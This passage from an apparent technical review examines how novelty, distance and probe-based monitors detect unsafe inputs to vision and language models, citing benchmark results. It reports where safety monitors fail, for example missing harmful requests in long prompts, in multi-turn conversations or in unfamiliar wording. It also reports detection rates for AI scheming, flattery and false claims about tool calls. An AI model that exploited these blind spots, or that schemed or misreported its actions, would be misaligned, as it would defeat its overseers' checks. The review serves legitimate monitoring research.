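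Their experiments suggest that a score's success at detecting one kind of shift is weak evidence that it will detect another. Among flows of different sizes trained on CelebA faces, those with better likelihoods on faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. The Diffusion Transformer's loss detected iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on textures.

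## Distance in learned embeddings: what the encoder discards cannot be flagged

Many monitors raise an alarm when an input's embedding, the network's internal description of it, is far from the embeddings of all the training inputs. The embedding usually comes from one of the network's later layers, and in a VAE it can be the latent mean μ(x). For such a monitor, premise 2 requires the encoder to place unfamiliar inputs far from familiar ones. The encoder in the linear example doesn't do this, because it gives (0, 20) the same latent as (0, 0).

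### Two ways to measure distance

The Mahalanobis distance summarises the training embeddings by their averages and their spread. For a classifier, the usual procedure has three steps:

1. Run the training inputs through the network and record each embedding h(x), usually from the last layer before the output.
2. Calculate the mean embedding m(c) of each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ of the deviations from the class means.
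3. For a new input, calculate the scaled distance to every class mean and keep the smallest.

The squared score is

D²(x) = min over c of ( h(x) − m(c) )ᵀ Σ⁻¹ ( h(x) − m(c) )

Suppose an embedding space has two uncorrelated dimensions with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the nearest class mean is (0, 0). The embeddings (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both 3 units from that mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.5 and 6. The second is more unusual because the training data vary less along the second dimension.

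A nearest-neighbour method stores every training embedding instead of a summary. The monitor measures the distance from the new embedding to each stored one and reports the k-th smallest distance or the average of the k smallest. This can reveal gaps that the Mahalanobis distance misses. If one class forms two tight clusters at −5 and 5, with its mean at 0, an input at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, but its nearest neighbours are 5 units away. But Euclidean distance weights every direction equally, so a direction with large but irrelevant variation can dominate the score.

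### Same latent, same decision

Both scores depend on the input only through its embedding, so they cannot detect anything the encoder discards. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) states this limit for robots that plan with a world model, a learned model that encodes observations as latents and predicts how those latents change after an action. A latent safety filter takes the current latent and a proposed action u, then either accepts the action or replaces it with a fallback such as braking.

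Let E(x) be the latent of an input x, and r(z, u) the filter's decision. For two inputs x and x′,

if E(x) = E(x′), then r(E(x), u) = r(E(x′), u) for every action u

This follows because r depends only on z and u. Suppose u is safe for x but a hazard for x′. The filter must accept u in both cases or refuse it in both, so it either misses the hazard or raises a false alarm. This holds for any threshold and any score, including posterior width, a distance, or a density estimated on the world model's latents. Randomising the decision doesn't help. If the filter accepts u with probability p, it misses the hazard with probability p and refuses the safe action with probability 1 − p, so the two error probabilities add up to 1.

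Two situations can have the same latent for different reasons. The sensors may not record the difference, as when a parked van hides a pedestrian, and then no encoder can recover it. If the sensors record the difference but the encoder discards it, a second encoder reading the same sensors could still use it.

Two inputs rarely get exactly the same embedding, but nearly identical embeddings are almost as harmful to a distance score. If two embeddings are ε apart, their distances to any stored embedding differ by at most ε, and so do their distances to their k-th nearest stored embeddings. A distance score therefore can't amplify a small difference between embeddings the way a trained classifier can.

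### Measuring how much a latent confuses

A neural encoder gives almost every recorded situation its own latent, so the data contain no exact matches to count. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latents and similar actions into cells. Each recorded transition (a situation, an action and its outcome) falls into one cell. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one hazardous transition.

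They prove that the overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter must refuse if it makes one decision per cell and misses no recorded hazard. Let cell j contain aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards. To miss nothing, the filter has to refuse every cell with bⱼ ≥ 1, and with it all the safe transitions there. The share of safe transitions it refuses is therefore at least

overlap = ( sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1 ) / ( sum of aⱼ over all cells )

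A filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches this minimum.

For example, suppose one cell has 50 safe transitions and no hazards, a second has 30 safe transitions and 1 hazard, and a third has 20 safe transitions and 19 hazards. The overlap is 50 percent. Accepting the second cell would reduce refusals of safe transitions to 20 percent but would miss one hazard in twenty. A few hazards in mostly safe cells can therefore raise the overlap considerably.

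The measure also depends on the size of the cells. If every cell held a single transition, the overlap would be zero for any latent, however uninformative, so overlaps can only be meaningfully compared at the same resolution and on the same data. The proof doesn't cover a trained classifier, because a classifier can make different decisions about transitions in the same cell.

### A maze experiment with three encoders

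Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three designs in a simulation where a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze. A block sits at a random position in each episode. The encoders receive two consecutive camera images of 64 × 64 pixels and the ball's position and velocity. Only the images show the block. An action is five pushes, and it counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The data come from 3,000 episodes of random actions, and 16.8 percent of the transitions are hazards.

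The designs differ in how they use the safety labels:

- The planner latent comes from a world model trained without the labels.
- The jointly trained latent comes from the same kind of world model, with a term in its training loss for predicting the labels.
- The safety latent comes from a separate encoder trained only on the labels. It has 20 numbers, whereas each of the others has 192.

The researchers trained the same small classifier on each latent and set its threshold on held-out hazards so that it would miss about 2 percent of them. They also built 600 scene pairs in which the ball and the action were identical, but the block's position made the action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. A filter separates a pair if it accepts the safe action and rejects the hazardous one.

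| Latent | Overlap | Hazards missed | Hazards due to the block missed | Scene pairs separated | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 0% | 30.2% |
| Jointly trained | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 10% | 31.8% |
| Safety | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 86% | 16.1% |

The planner latent contained almost no trace of the block. The median distance between the two scenes of a pair was about 0.00001 times the typical distance between hazard scenes from different pairs. The filter gave both scenes of each pair the same decision, refusing both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. It therefore made one error in each of the 600 pairs, as the limit predicts. Mootz and colleagues tested classifiers instead of distance scores, but a nearest-neighbour score on this latent could not have separated the pairs either, because its values for the two scenes would have differed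 by no more than the distance between them.

All three filters missed about 2 percent of hazards overall, but the filter on the planner latent missed 15.3 percent of those due to the block. The overall miss rate hid this weakness because most hazards in the maze involve walls, which the filter detected well.

Without a filter, the planner reached 72 percent of the goals that the block left reachable, but 37 percent of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11 percent in contact with the block. The filter on the planner latent reduced these contacts to 1 and 3 percent, but the planner then reached only 39 percent of the goals. With the filter on the jointly trained latent, it reached 32 percent. With the filter on the safety latent, it still reached 72 percent, with wall contacts in 6 percent of episodes and block contacts in 1 percent. The more restrictive filters had fewer wall contacts,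 so the advantage of the safety latent was that the planner reached more goals.

The safety latent had the lowest overlap at every resolution that Mootz and colleagues tried. With 50 groups of latents instead of 100, its overlap was 52–54 percent, compared with at least 97 percent for the other two. With 200 groups, it was 37 percent, compared with at least 78 percent.

How the information is presented also matters. The same small classifier refused 25.9 percent of safe actions when it read the full state of the simulation, including the block's position, and fewer when it read the safety latent. The full state contains everything needed to decide, so the safety latent's advantage must come from presenting the information in a form that a small classifier can use.

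The experiment covers one environment and one world model, and the planner and jointly trained latents each come from a single training run. The label term in the joint training had a weight of one, and a larger weight might have preserved more information about the block. Still, the planner latent shows that an encoder can leave out an object that is visible to its camera. The encoder was trained to make the next latent predictable, which it could do without representing the block.

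### What classifiers leave out

Training similarly favors image classifiers that ignore details they do not need to distinguish their classes. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, to 95 percent accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. They then used photographs of dogs as novel inputs. The network had not needed the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the dogs' embeddings overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

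To estimate how much of the error a better score could remove, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on embeddings of both familiar and novel images. The embeddings came from larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A real monitor would not have the novel images to train on. The oracle still made errors on held-out images from difficult sets such as ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects outside the 1,000 classes.

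Li, Lu and colleagues call the oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible, but the oracle is a linear classifier, and a nonlinear one can sometimes do better. Suppose a one-dimensional embedding has mean 0 for both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 for familiar inputs and 10 for novel ones. No linear classifier can exceed an AUROC of 0.5, but scoring inputs by their distance from 0 gives 0.94. The oracle's error therefore only estimates how much information is missing, and a more flexible classifier might recover some of what the oracle misses.

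Distances can also be unreliable when the embedding contains the right information. If novel inputs differ from familiar ones in only a few directions, random variation in the others can hide the difference. Suppose every direction has a standard deviation of 1, and novel inputs differ by four standard deviations in one of them. The Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.995 if it uses only that direction, but about 0.64 if it also includes 511 directions with no difference.

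Li, Lu and colleagues measured this effect by applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the familiar and novel embeddings together. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the highest AUROC. Across four networks, this raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the choice did not transfer between datasets; for one network, the 32 components that helped to detect ImageNet-OOD made detection considerably worse on textures and on iNaturalist photographs.

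Methods that select or reweight directions using only familiar data were less successful. Two of them, Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, improved detection of ImageNet-OOD for ResNets but barely changed it or worsened it for vision transformers, a newer type of image network. Scaling by the covariance can also hurt detection. With ResNet-50 embeddings, gradually replacing the covariance Σ with the identity matrix steadily improved the Gaussian model's detection of ImageNet-OOD, even though the model fit familiar images less well.

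### Training a network to preserve distances

Researchers have responded by changing the training so that the encoder keeps different inputs apart. They call the problem feature collapse, which occurs when an encoder maps distinct inputs to the same embedding. It differs from posterior collapse because the embedding can still vary between classes. The remedy is to impose a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, write as

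L₁ d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ d(x, x′)

where d is a distance between inputs and both constants are positive. The lower bound rules out feature collapse, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing very large changes in the embedding.

Spectral normalisation is the most common way to pursue this. It limits the largest factor by which each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. On its own, this gives only the upper bound, since a matrix of zeros satisfies it and collapses everything. The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. If a block computes x + g(x), and g changes by at most α times the change in x, with α below 1, then the change in g cannot cancel the change in x. The distance between two inputs therefore changes by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. For N such blocks, as *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained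 Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) sets out, the bounds multiply:

(1 − α)ᴺ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)ᴺ ‖x − x′‖

This guarantee can be weak. With ten blocks and α = 0.5, the lower factor is about 0.001 and the upper one about 58, so two equally distant pairs of inputs could have embedding distances that differ by a factor of 59,000. Some methods do not enforce the lower bound. For instance, *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) adds normalised layers to a pretrained network and assumes that the network itself has not collapsed.

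Three methods use distance-aware embeddings in different ways:

- Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), learns a centre for each class and scores an input by its distance from the nearest one. Instead of spectral normalisation, it penalises gradients that are too large or too small. In a two-dimensional test, penalising only large gradients gave much worse uncertainty estimates.
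- The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process as the output layer. A Gaussian process predicts from an input's similarity to the training points, and its variance grows with distance from them.
- Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) also uses spectral normalisation, but fits a Gaussian to each class's embeddings after training. A low density indicates novelty, while the entropy of the class probabilities indicates ambiguity.

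In the simplest case of SNGP, with one noise-free training point and a Gaussian-shaped similarity function with a length scale of 1, the variance at distance d from that point is 1 − exp(−d²). This gives 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. The variance therefore separates near inputs from far ones, but it barely increases beyond that because it levels off at 1.

Even if an encoder preserves distances in the input space, important differences may be small. In a 64 × 64 greyscale image with brightness from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 6.4. Adding a pedestrian who covers 40 pixels and changes each by 0.5 moves it 3.2. An encoder that preserved these distances perfectly would make the harmless change appear more novel.

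A continuous encoder that compresses images from 3,072 values to 20 must give some different images the same latent. It could still separate all images of the familiar kind if they vary in only a few ways, but novel images may vary in other ways.

### How well distance-aware training works

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes SNGP as matching an ensemble's calibration and novelty detection while needing close to the compute of running one network. DUQ has been harder to scale. In *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022), it failed to produce a reasonable model on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet until the researchers replaced the gradient penalty with spectral normalisation. After that change, its AUROC on house numbers was 0.89, compared with 0.90 for DDU and 0.83 for an ensemble.

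Those figures do not isolate the effect of preserving distance, but Jimenez and Katzfuss come closer by comparing networks with and without spectral normalisation. They measured collapse by the share of an embedding's total variance that lies within classes. In an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, this share fell below their cutoff of 0.2 before the last layer, whereas with spectral normalisation it stayed above the cutoff until the last layer.

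However, an earlier layer of the ordinary network also had enough variation within classes while still separating the classes well. A monitor could therefore read that layer, with no need to retrain the network. Jimenez and Katzfuss tested this with DDU's density score on networks trained on ordinary and ambiguous handwritten digits, using FashionMNIST as the novel data:

| Network | Last layer | Last layer, with spectral normalisation | Earlier layer |
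|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG-16 | 0.93 | not applicable | 1.0 |

Spectral normalisation did not visibly change the ResNet's AUROC, though the test was too easy to show much improvement. VGG-16 has no residual connections, so spectral normalisation cannot provide the lower bound, but using an earlier layer still raised its AUROC. The choice of layer to monitor can therefore matter as much as the training method.

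In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that preserving distance can help. They took inputs from 13 real tabular datasets and generated the targets themselves, so they could calculate how uncertain a model ought to be at each point. They compared eight neural methods with and without spectral normalisation, and used strong weight decay, an ordinary form of regularisation, as a control.

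Spectral normalisation raised the rank correlation between distances among nearby inputs and distances among their embeddings by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.01 for weight decay. In the four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features, it also raised the rank correlation between estimated and correct epistemic uncertainty by 0.10 to 0.11. Weight decay achieved at most about half that gain. Better preservation of distance statistically accounted for much of the improvement in two of the four methods, but not in the other two. Methods based on disagreement between networks did not improve.

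Wizgall and colleagues also tested whether distance itself is a good guide to novelty. They trained models on 11 chemical measurements of white wines and used red wines as the novel inputs. They then repeated the test on a subset in which the red and white wines had the same distribution of Mahalanobis distances from the training data, with an average of 134 wines of each colour. The table gives the AUROCs.

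| Score | All wines | Distances matched |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Distance to the 10 nearest neighbours | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| SNGP | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The matching guarantees that the Mahalanobis distance will do badly, so its fall to near 0.5 is unsurprising. SNGP's fall is more informative because it was almost as large, even though a classifier that had seen both colours could still separate them easily. The red wines in the matched subset had unusual combinations of measurements, such as low sulphur dioxide with high acidity. Both distances used the original measurements, so no encoder had discarded anything, but they gave too little weight to the combinations that distinguish red wine from white. Distance-aware training can preserve information for a monitor, but it cannot determine which differences the monitor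 should treat as important.

This is one small shift in a tabular dataset, and Wizgall and colleagues treat it as an illustration.

### Large pretrained embeddings

Another response is to use an encoder trained on much more varied data. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks can discard the features that distinguish dogs from cats, but one trained on a large share of the images on the internet is more likely to represent them. Li, Lu and colleagues compared 54 networks spanning nine types of architecture and six kinds of pretraining. Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet were generally also better at detecting novel images.

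The improvement is substantial even for a simple score. A monitor can flag images for which the classifier's highest class probability falls below a threshold, chosen so that it flags 5 percent of familiar images. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this monitor misses 77 percent of ImageNet-OOD images and 66 percent of texture images. With DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, it misses 56 and 48 percent. The monitor uses classifier confidence rather than distance, but the confidence comes from the same embeddings, so these results suggest that larger networks represent more of the relevant differences.

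The oracle's errors also shrank as the networks grew, though only slowly on ImageNet-OOD. With DINOv2 ViT-G/14, its AUROC was still more than 5 percent short of perfect, even though it had trained on examples of the novel images. The best of six standard scores did worse than the oracle at every size. Li, Lu and colleagues closed much of that gap by choosing the most useful directions for the Mahalanobis distance, again using the novel data. A large encoder may therefore contain information about a novel object that a general-purpose distance does not use.

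The content of the pretraining data matters as well as the amount. Some of the 54 networks had been trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come, and they detected those images much better than other networks with similar accuracy. An engineer can therefore improve detection by choosing an encoder whose training data include the kinds of objects the system might encounter. For the same reason, though, a benchmark can overstate how well an encoder will detect objects absent from its pretraining.

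## Novel inputs and inappropriate inputs are different targets

Even an encoder that preserved every relevant difference would only make novelty easier to detect, whereas an operator wants to prevent harm. Premise 3 connects the two by assuming that unfamiliar inputs are the ones that matter for safety. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) observe that many language model failures occur in unusual situations, and that developers will fail to foresee some situations however much safety data they collect. This is a good reason to take the premise seriously.

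### Four combinations

However, novelty and harm do not always occur together, so there are four combinations:

| Input | Language-model example | Robot example | Response of a perfect novelty alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and harmless | A request for a bread recipe | An empty aisle in the usual warehouse | None, correctly |
| Familiar and harmful | A plain request for help with a common kind of fraud | A worker stepping in front of the robot in that aisle | None, so it misses the harm |
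| Novel and harmless | A polite question in Swahili, when the training data were in English | The same aisle with a newly painted floor | A false alarm |
| Novel and harmful | A chatbot's false claim that a failed software call succeeded, when every call in training succeeded | A glass door, when the training buildings had none | A correct alarm |

The request for help with fraud is a problem for any uncertainty score, not only for novelty detectors. A language model trained on thousands of descriptions of the fraud can answer the request well. Its epistemic uncertainty is low because its training data covers the subject, and its aleatoric uncertainty is low because the request is clear. Even perfect estimates of both would give no reason to raise an alarm.

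The following counts are invented. They show what happens when a perfect novelty detector screens 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Harmless | Harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel (alarm) | 500 | 40 | 540 |
| Familiar (no alarm) | 9,400 | 60 | 9,460 |
| Total | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

The detector misses 60 percent of the harmful inputs and flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. Its AUROC is 1 for novelty but only 0.67 for harm. If ties count as half, the AUROC for harm is

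½ + ½ [ P(novel | harmful) − P(novel | harmless) ] = ½ + ½ (0.40 − 0.05)

Premise 3 therefore requires novelty to be more common among harmful inputs than among harmless ones. Even a perfect novelty detector would be no better than chance at finding harmful inputs if novelty were equally common in both groups, and worse if novelty were less common among the harmful ones.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) similarly argues that a monitor should reject inputs outside the model's scope, defined as the set of inputs on which the model's predictions are correct, rather than inputs outside the training distribution. The two sets differ because a model can be right about some novel inputs and wrong about some familiar ones.

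One of their examples uses a network that classifies 93.7 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. When they doubled the brightness, accuracy fell to 80.4 percent. Suppose half of all images are brightened, and a perfect novelty detector rejects exactly those images. It would miss 24 percent of the network's errors, because those occur on ordinary images, and reject 46 percent of the correct predictions.

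Errors are more closely related to harm than novelty is, but a language model can also do harm by answering correctly, as in the fraud example. A monitor for such requests has to recognise their content.

### Classifiers that learned the wrong cues

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called hidden states or activations, for every token (a word or part of a word) in a prompt. Engineers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations from prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. If the activations represent harmfulness in a general way, a probe trained on one collection of prompts should also work on another.

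Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *False Sense of Security* on models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Their probes used the last layer's activations at the last token, and these activations can depend on the whole prompt. For the main test, they trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless collection, then applied it to collections it had not seen. The table gives the range of accuracy across models and training sets.

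| Test prompts | Classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the training collections | Over 98% |
| Harmless prompts from an unseen collection, Dolly | 79–95% |
| Harmful prompts from an unseen collection, HarmBench | 0–31% |
| Harmful prompts from an unseen collection, AdvBench | 0.4–43% |
| Harmless rewrites of harmful prompts | 8–37% |
| The same rewrites in different wording | 83–100% |
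| Harmless prompts with alarming words | 20–60% |

The probes labelled most unfamiliar harmful prompts as harmless. A badly placed threshold cannot fully explain this, because one probe for the largest Llama model flagged 5.4 percent of the harmless Dolly prompts but only 0.4 percent of the harmful AdvBench prompts.

To create the harmless rewrites, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in a prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92 percent of the rewrites. When GPT-4o then paraphrased these prompts, the probes classified nearly all of them as harmless, which suggests the probes had learned how harmful prompts are phrased. They also relied on individual words, since they flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

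The probes' success on the reworded prompts has another possible explanation. Rewording made the phrasing less like that of the harmful training set, and the probes tended to accept anything that didn't resemble that set. The same tendency made them miss unfamiliar harmful prompts. On either explanation, the probes had not learned a general concept of harm.

High accuracy on familiar data did not reveal this. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, classified 84 to 100 percent of familiar prompts correctly. The language models themselves did much better than the probes on varied data. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, all three were correct on at least 96.5 percent of the prompts in each of four collections. The models could therefore distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the probes had not learned to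 detect that distinction in the activations.

### What this implies for uncertainty scores

These probes are trained classifiers, not uncertainty estimates. Wang and colleagues did not test posterior width, distance or likelihood, so their figures are not error rates for an alarm based on uncertainty.

The probe results are still relevant because even probes trained on labels showing which prompts were harmful learned cues that failed on new data. An uncertainty score uses no such labels, so nothing in how it is built makes it more sensitive to harmfulness than to topic, length or language.

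Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations along their two main directions of variation. Harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites lay close together, while prompts from unseen collections formed separate clusters. If distances in the full space follow the same pattern, a distance alarm would give the bomb and bread prompts similar scores. It might flag an unseen collection whether or not the prompts in it were harmful.

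A novelty score could be useful alongside a classifier. The classifier can detect familiar kinds of harm, and the novelty score might flag unfamiliar harmful prompts that the classifier labels harmless. But the combination would still flag novel harmless prompts.

### Probes that generalise better

Later work shows that the failures Wang and colleagues found are not inevitable. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes on many collections and tested each probe on a collection left out of its training. They used 13 collections, nine of which contained malicious prompts, and models from the same three families. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC on HarmBench was 0.81. Wang and colleagues' probes for the same model had flagged only 7.5 to 29 percent of HarmBench prompts. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the more varied training data probably helped.

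David and Fomin then added a short instruction after each prompt, asking the model to classify the prompt, and read the activations at the end of the instruction. This raised the AUROC on HarmBench to 0.91. Across all nine malicious collections, the average gain was 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen. Asking the model to sort prompts into unexplained classes "A" and "B" worked about as well as naming the classes malicious and benign. David and Fomin therefore attribute the gain to the request to classify and do not claim that the probe detects true harmfulness.

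*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers tested the probes on several kinds of data that differed from the training data. The table compares a simple probe, which averages its scores over all tokens, with the probe they selected for further study and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a separate language model they asked to classify each prompt.

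| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags harmless questions about security | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Flags harmless, very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Misses short attack requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses attack requests in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses attacks that develop over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

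The averaging probe missed nearly every attack request in very long prompts. Such prompts can contain about a million tokens, so a harmful sentence barely changes the average. The selected probe computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest, so harmless text cannot dilute a high score. It missed only 3 percent of attack requests, even though it was trained only on short prompts. Training another kind of probe directly on long prompts reduced its miss rate to 1.3 percent, but the training cost 22 times as much.

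The harmless questions about security are an especially useful test because they resemble attack requests in subject and vocabulary. The selected probe flagged fewer of them than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It did worse on conversations whose harmful purpose emerges gradually, missing about a quarter of them. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two monitors, using Gemini 2.5 Flash only for the 8 percent of cases where the probe was least certain. The combination had a lower estimated error than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide. Google DeepMind has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

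McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, targeted a broader category, any conversation in which the model's answer could have serious consequences. They trained probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes, messages about mental health and tasks that involve software tools. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, their best probe caught 43 percent of high-stakes conversations, while the best monitor that used a full language model caught 55 percent. The probe required about a millionth as much computation as such monitors. Adding 32 labelled examples from the new setting to its training data improved its AUROC.

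The test was probably easier than real use because McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous conversations. "High-stakes" is also a different target from "harmful". A patient's question about chest pain is high-stakes, but the right response is to answer it well. An operator might want to route that question to a better model rather than block it.

### Direct tests of novelty scores on harmful text

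All three projects trained probes on labelled examples of what the probes were meant to detect. Fewer published studies test alarms that learn only from acceptable text, and most of those use distance, density or perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts a text) rather than the posterior width of a latent-variable model. Whether posterior width can flag harmful prompts is therefore largely untested.

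*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports an early attempt to detect harmful prompts by how far their activations were from those of ordinary requests for help, using a variant of the Mahalanobis distance. With activations from a model of 52 billion parameters, the AUROC for harmful prompts was about 0.85. Giving the detector ten harmful examples raised it to 0.94. With the same number of examples, a model of 13 million parameters reached 0.86, about the same as the model 4,000 times larger had reached without any.

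More recent results vary greatly with the test data. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes T3, which compares a text's embeddings from three models with those of about 40,000 safe prompts. The better of its two versions had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99 on six collections of toxic text. On XSTest, from which Wang and colleagues took their alarmingly worded questions, the two versions scored only 0.58 and 0.68.

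Differences other than harm may explain much of the high scores. Ganguly and colleagues compared toxic text from one source with safe instructions from another, and several of the toxic collections consist of social-media posts. A detector could separate posts from instructions without detecting toxicity. Ganguly and colleagues also report AUROCs of about 0.95 or more for T3's better version in each language of a multilingual collection, but the safe text was in English, so the test can't show whether T3 would flag a harmless Japanese prompt. A fairer comparison would use harmless posts and harmless prompts in each language.

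Standard scores sometimes ranked harmful prompts as more typical than safe ones. A Gaussian mixture, which estimates the density of safe embeddings, had an AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench and 0.23 on XSTest. One plausible reason is that many harmful requests are short, ordinary English sentences, while the safe collection also includes unusual topics and formats. Novelty would then be less common among harmful prompts than among safe ones, so by premise 3 an alarm based on it would do worse than chance.

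Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, explains mathematically how such reversals can happen for one simple score, the similarity between a response and the average safe response. Let every embedding have length 1, and let μₛ and μᵤ be the mean embeddings of safe and unsafe responses. On average, safe responses score higher than unsafe ones by

‖μₛ‖ − μₛ·μᵤ / ‖μₛ‖

Suppose μₛ has length 0.5 and μᵤ points in the same direction. On average, safe responses score 0.2 higher than unsafe ones if μᵤ has length 0.3, but 0.2 lower if it has length 0.7. The safe data are identical in both cases, so we cannot tell from them whether high similarity indicates safety or danger.

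Kadadekar tested the score with four embedding models on two human-labelled datasets, comparing safe and unsafe responses to the same or similarly mixed sets of prompts. The AUROC ranged from 0.457 to 0.545. Scoring responses along the direction from the unsafe average to the safe average raised it to 0.588–0.738. The embeddings therefore contained some information about safety, but the score reflected it only when computed with unsafe examples. This result concerns similarity to a single average, so it doesn't rule out methods that also model how safe data vary.

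Feng and colleagues tested one of those methods, the Mahalanobis distance, combined with a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They left seven kinds of failure out of the training data and set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 1 percent of familiar safe conversations. The table gives the share of conversations flagged with a nine-billion-parameter model.

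| Test conversations | Guard model | Guard model with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| False claims about software tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Insecure program code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Average over all seven unfamiliar failures | 31.3% | 38.1% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% |

Adding distance improved detection of every type of unfamiliar failure, which supports using novelty as a second signal. Detection rose most on deliberately evasive prompts, from 46.3 to 64.7 percent, although Kramár and colleagues found such prompts difficult for every monitor they tested. But the combined monitor missed more than half of the unfamiliar failures on average, and it flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili. The score responded much more strongly to an unfamiliar language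 than to unfamiliar misconduct.

Feng and colleagues reduced the false alarm rate in Swahili to 7.6 percent by adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that define what is familiar. The average detection rate across the seven unfamiliar failures and the familiar kinds of harm stayed at 44.8 percent. This correction is easy once someone has noticed the problem and checked that the conversations are harmless. However, it could also make harmful Swahili conversations look familiar, leaving the guard model to detect them. The benchmark does not test this because it includes no harmful Swahili conversations.

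## Ensemble disagreement as the main alternative

Posterior width, density and distance usually come from one trained model, so they cannot show whether another model that fits the training data equally well would have given a different answer. Engineers can get such models by building a deep ensemble, which means training the same architecture several times with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. They then measure how much the models disagree about an input.

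Training pushes all members of an ensemble towards similar answers on familiar inputs. Nothing forces them to agree on unfamiliar inputs, so disagreement should rise there. But an ensemble never compares an input with its training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which deals with networks that replace slow engineering simulations, therefore warns that engineers have to test whether the members diverge on unfamiliar inputs.

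### How to compute disagreement

The split of entropy into an aleatoric and an epistemic part applies here with the ensemble members as the plausible models, so the mutual information measures their disagreement. Suppose two models predict whether a stack of blocks will fall:

| Probability of a fall, models 1 and 2 | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
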